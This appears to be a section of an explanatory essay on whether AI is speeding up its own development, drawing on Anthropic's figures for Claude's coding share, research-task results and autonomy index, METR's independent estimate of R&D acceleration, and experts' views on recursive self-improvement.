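AI companies come closer to Good's chain than the A-Evolve-Training experiment did, because their staff use each new model to help build the next one. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves, especially Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic reports figures on how much code Claude writes, how well it does on research tasks, how much of the company's research it can handle under supervision, and how fast new models improve.

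### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company counts lines that reach its production software and that its records can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be too low, because the records have gaps and other software, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

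But this share doesn't show how much work Claude has taken over. If engineers write as much as before and Claude adds four lines for each of theirs, its share is 80% even though it has replaced none of their work. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. Such work may be valuable without making the next model more capable.

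The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

### Research tasks

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

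So later Claude models are much better than earlier ones at one task in building AI. Good's argument requires this kind of improvement from one machine to the next. The result doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times as fast. The company warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Code that experts have already tuned leaves much less room for improvement, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

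Anthropic has also tried the more open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about \$18,000 of computing. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

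It is harder to test whether a model can choose a good research direction. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed the work up to that point to various Claude models and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

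These percentages make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. The models have become better at avoiding some human mistakes, but in 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, their suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says Claude still lags far behind people in choosing goals.

### Work that AI does under supervision

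In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions and the August figures for the top three levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
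|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | about 64% or more |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution alone | none |

The share at AL4 had been less than 1% in February. A person still supplies the prompt and supervises the work at this level, although Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the work as "driven" by Claude, which could suggest that Claude decides what to study.

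Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings, according to its September post. These records may capture little of the conversations in which people decided what to try. The index also measures the share of the work that Claude leads, which may differ from its share of the progress. If Claude leads mostly routine tasks, 26% of the work may produce much less than 26% of the improvement in the next model.

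OpenAI announced its own milestone in the same month, an automated "research intern". The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* explains that OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose this definition and judged that it had met it. Because people direct the work, a completed task doesn't show that the system would have succeeded alone.

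OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated "researcher" by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of his company xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not yet fully automated.

### From faster work to faster progress

A company can do more work without improving its models any faster. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the company's best unreleased model put the figure at about 12 times in informal polls.

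These answers are poor evidence because people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, gave the October polls very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Even if the answers were accurate, Claude wouldn't improve 12 times as fast, because AI doesn't speed up every part of the process. Suppose half the time in a project goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on work that it doesn't affect. The project then takes about 54% as long, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. However fast the AI became, it could at most double the project's speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

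At Anthropic, much of the delay comes from limited human attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents working interactively with staff put in six times as many hours as the staff did. But agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which covers the same study. Human review of Claude's code has become another bottleneck.

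In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic described the overall speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below twofold. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above twofold.

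METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November with an outside estimate. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They relied partly on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

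METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models did not cause this acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mainly to AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

METR's figures don't imply that AI alone has doubled the pace of progress. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without that contribution progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI raises the pace by about two thirds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. With the same 80% share, AI would then multiply the pace by about 1.2 or 2.1. The earlier pace already included some help from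 AI, so a comparison with no AI at all would show a larger effect.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result also depends on how the benchmarks are analysed, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies reduces the estimate to 1.4. The index may exaggerate the acceleration because it uses tasks with easily checked answers, or because progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

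The 80% figure is even harder to confirm, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without Claude. METR had to judge this from indirect evidence, and Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

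METR's findings cover only one company. A month earlier, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) wrote that it was unclear how much AI was speeding up AI research, in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. They noted that no leading developer systematically reports how much of its improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. That figure would matter most for Good's argument, because a machine that only carries out people's ideas is not designing its successor.

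### Whether AI could do it without people

Sarma and colleagues also found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This agrees with Anthropic's report that none of its research has reached AL5. The finding doesn't show what these systems could do if people let them try.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. He thinks attempts to have AI train and improve new systems have brought minor improvements and no great creative leaps. Anthropic's response to this kind of doubt is that AI rarely advances through great leaps. It says most progress comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, work it says Claude now does well. If that is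 right, AI could contribute a great deal while people continue to choose the direction.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks that AI companies are much closer to larger leaps. He sees steady progress toward fully autonomous research in Anthropic's charts, which he calls "extremely scary". The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extends the same trend and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both assume that the remaining tasks will be automated as the earlier ones were. The rise from under 1% to 26% concerns tasks that a person sets and supervises, so it is weak evidence of how hard it will be to do without that person.

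Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense". He told Live Science for its article *Could AI ever build itself?* that programs have improved themselves for decades, for example through evolutionary search, but that research into more powerful successors is far harder. He thinks a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

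Designing a more capable successor doesn't always require better hardware. The coding agents that rewrote their own scaffolds became more capable without new chips, and people could keep supplying chips to a system that designed its own successors. Fixed hardware might eventually limit the gains, but it wouldn't prevent the first several generations.

Bentley's point about testing is more serious, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made a similar one. According to Business Standard, Hassabis said a system can check its own ideas in games, mathematics and programming, but success in most real situations is much harder to measure. Anthropic's best results and most of METR's published evidence come from tasks with a clear score.

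Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects "lossy self-improvement", in which friction grows as models become more complex and people still have to manage that complexity. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this. The most direct test would be to let an AI system develop a leading model from start to finish, but no company is likely to trust one with billions of dollars of computing soon.
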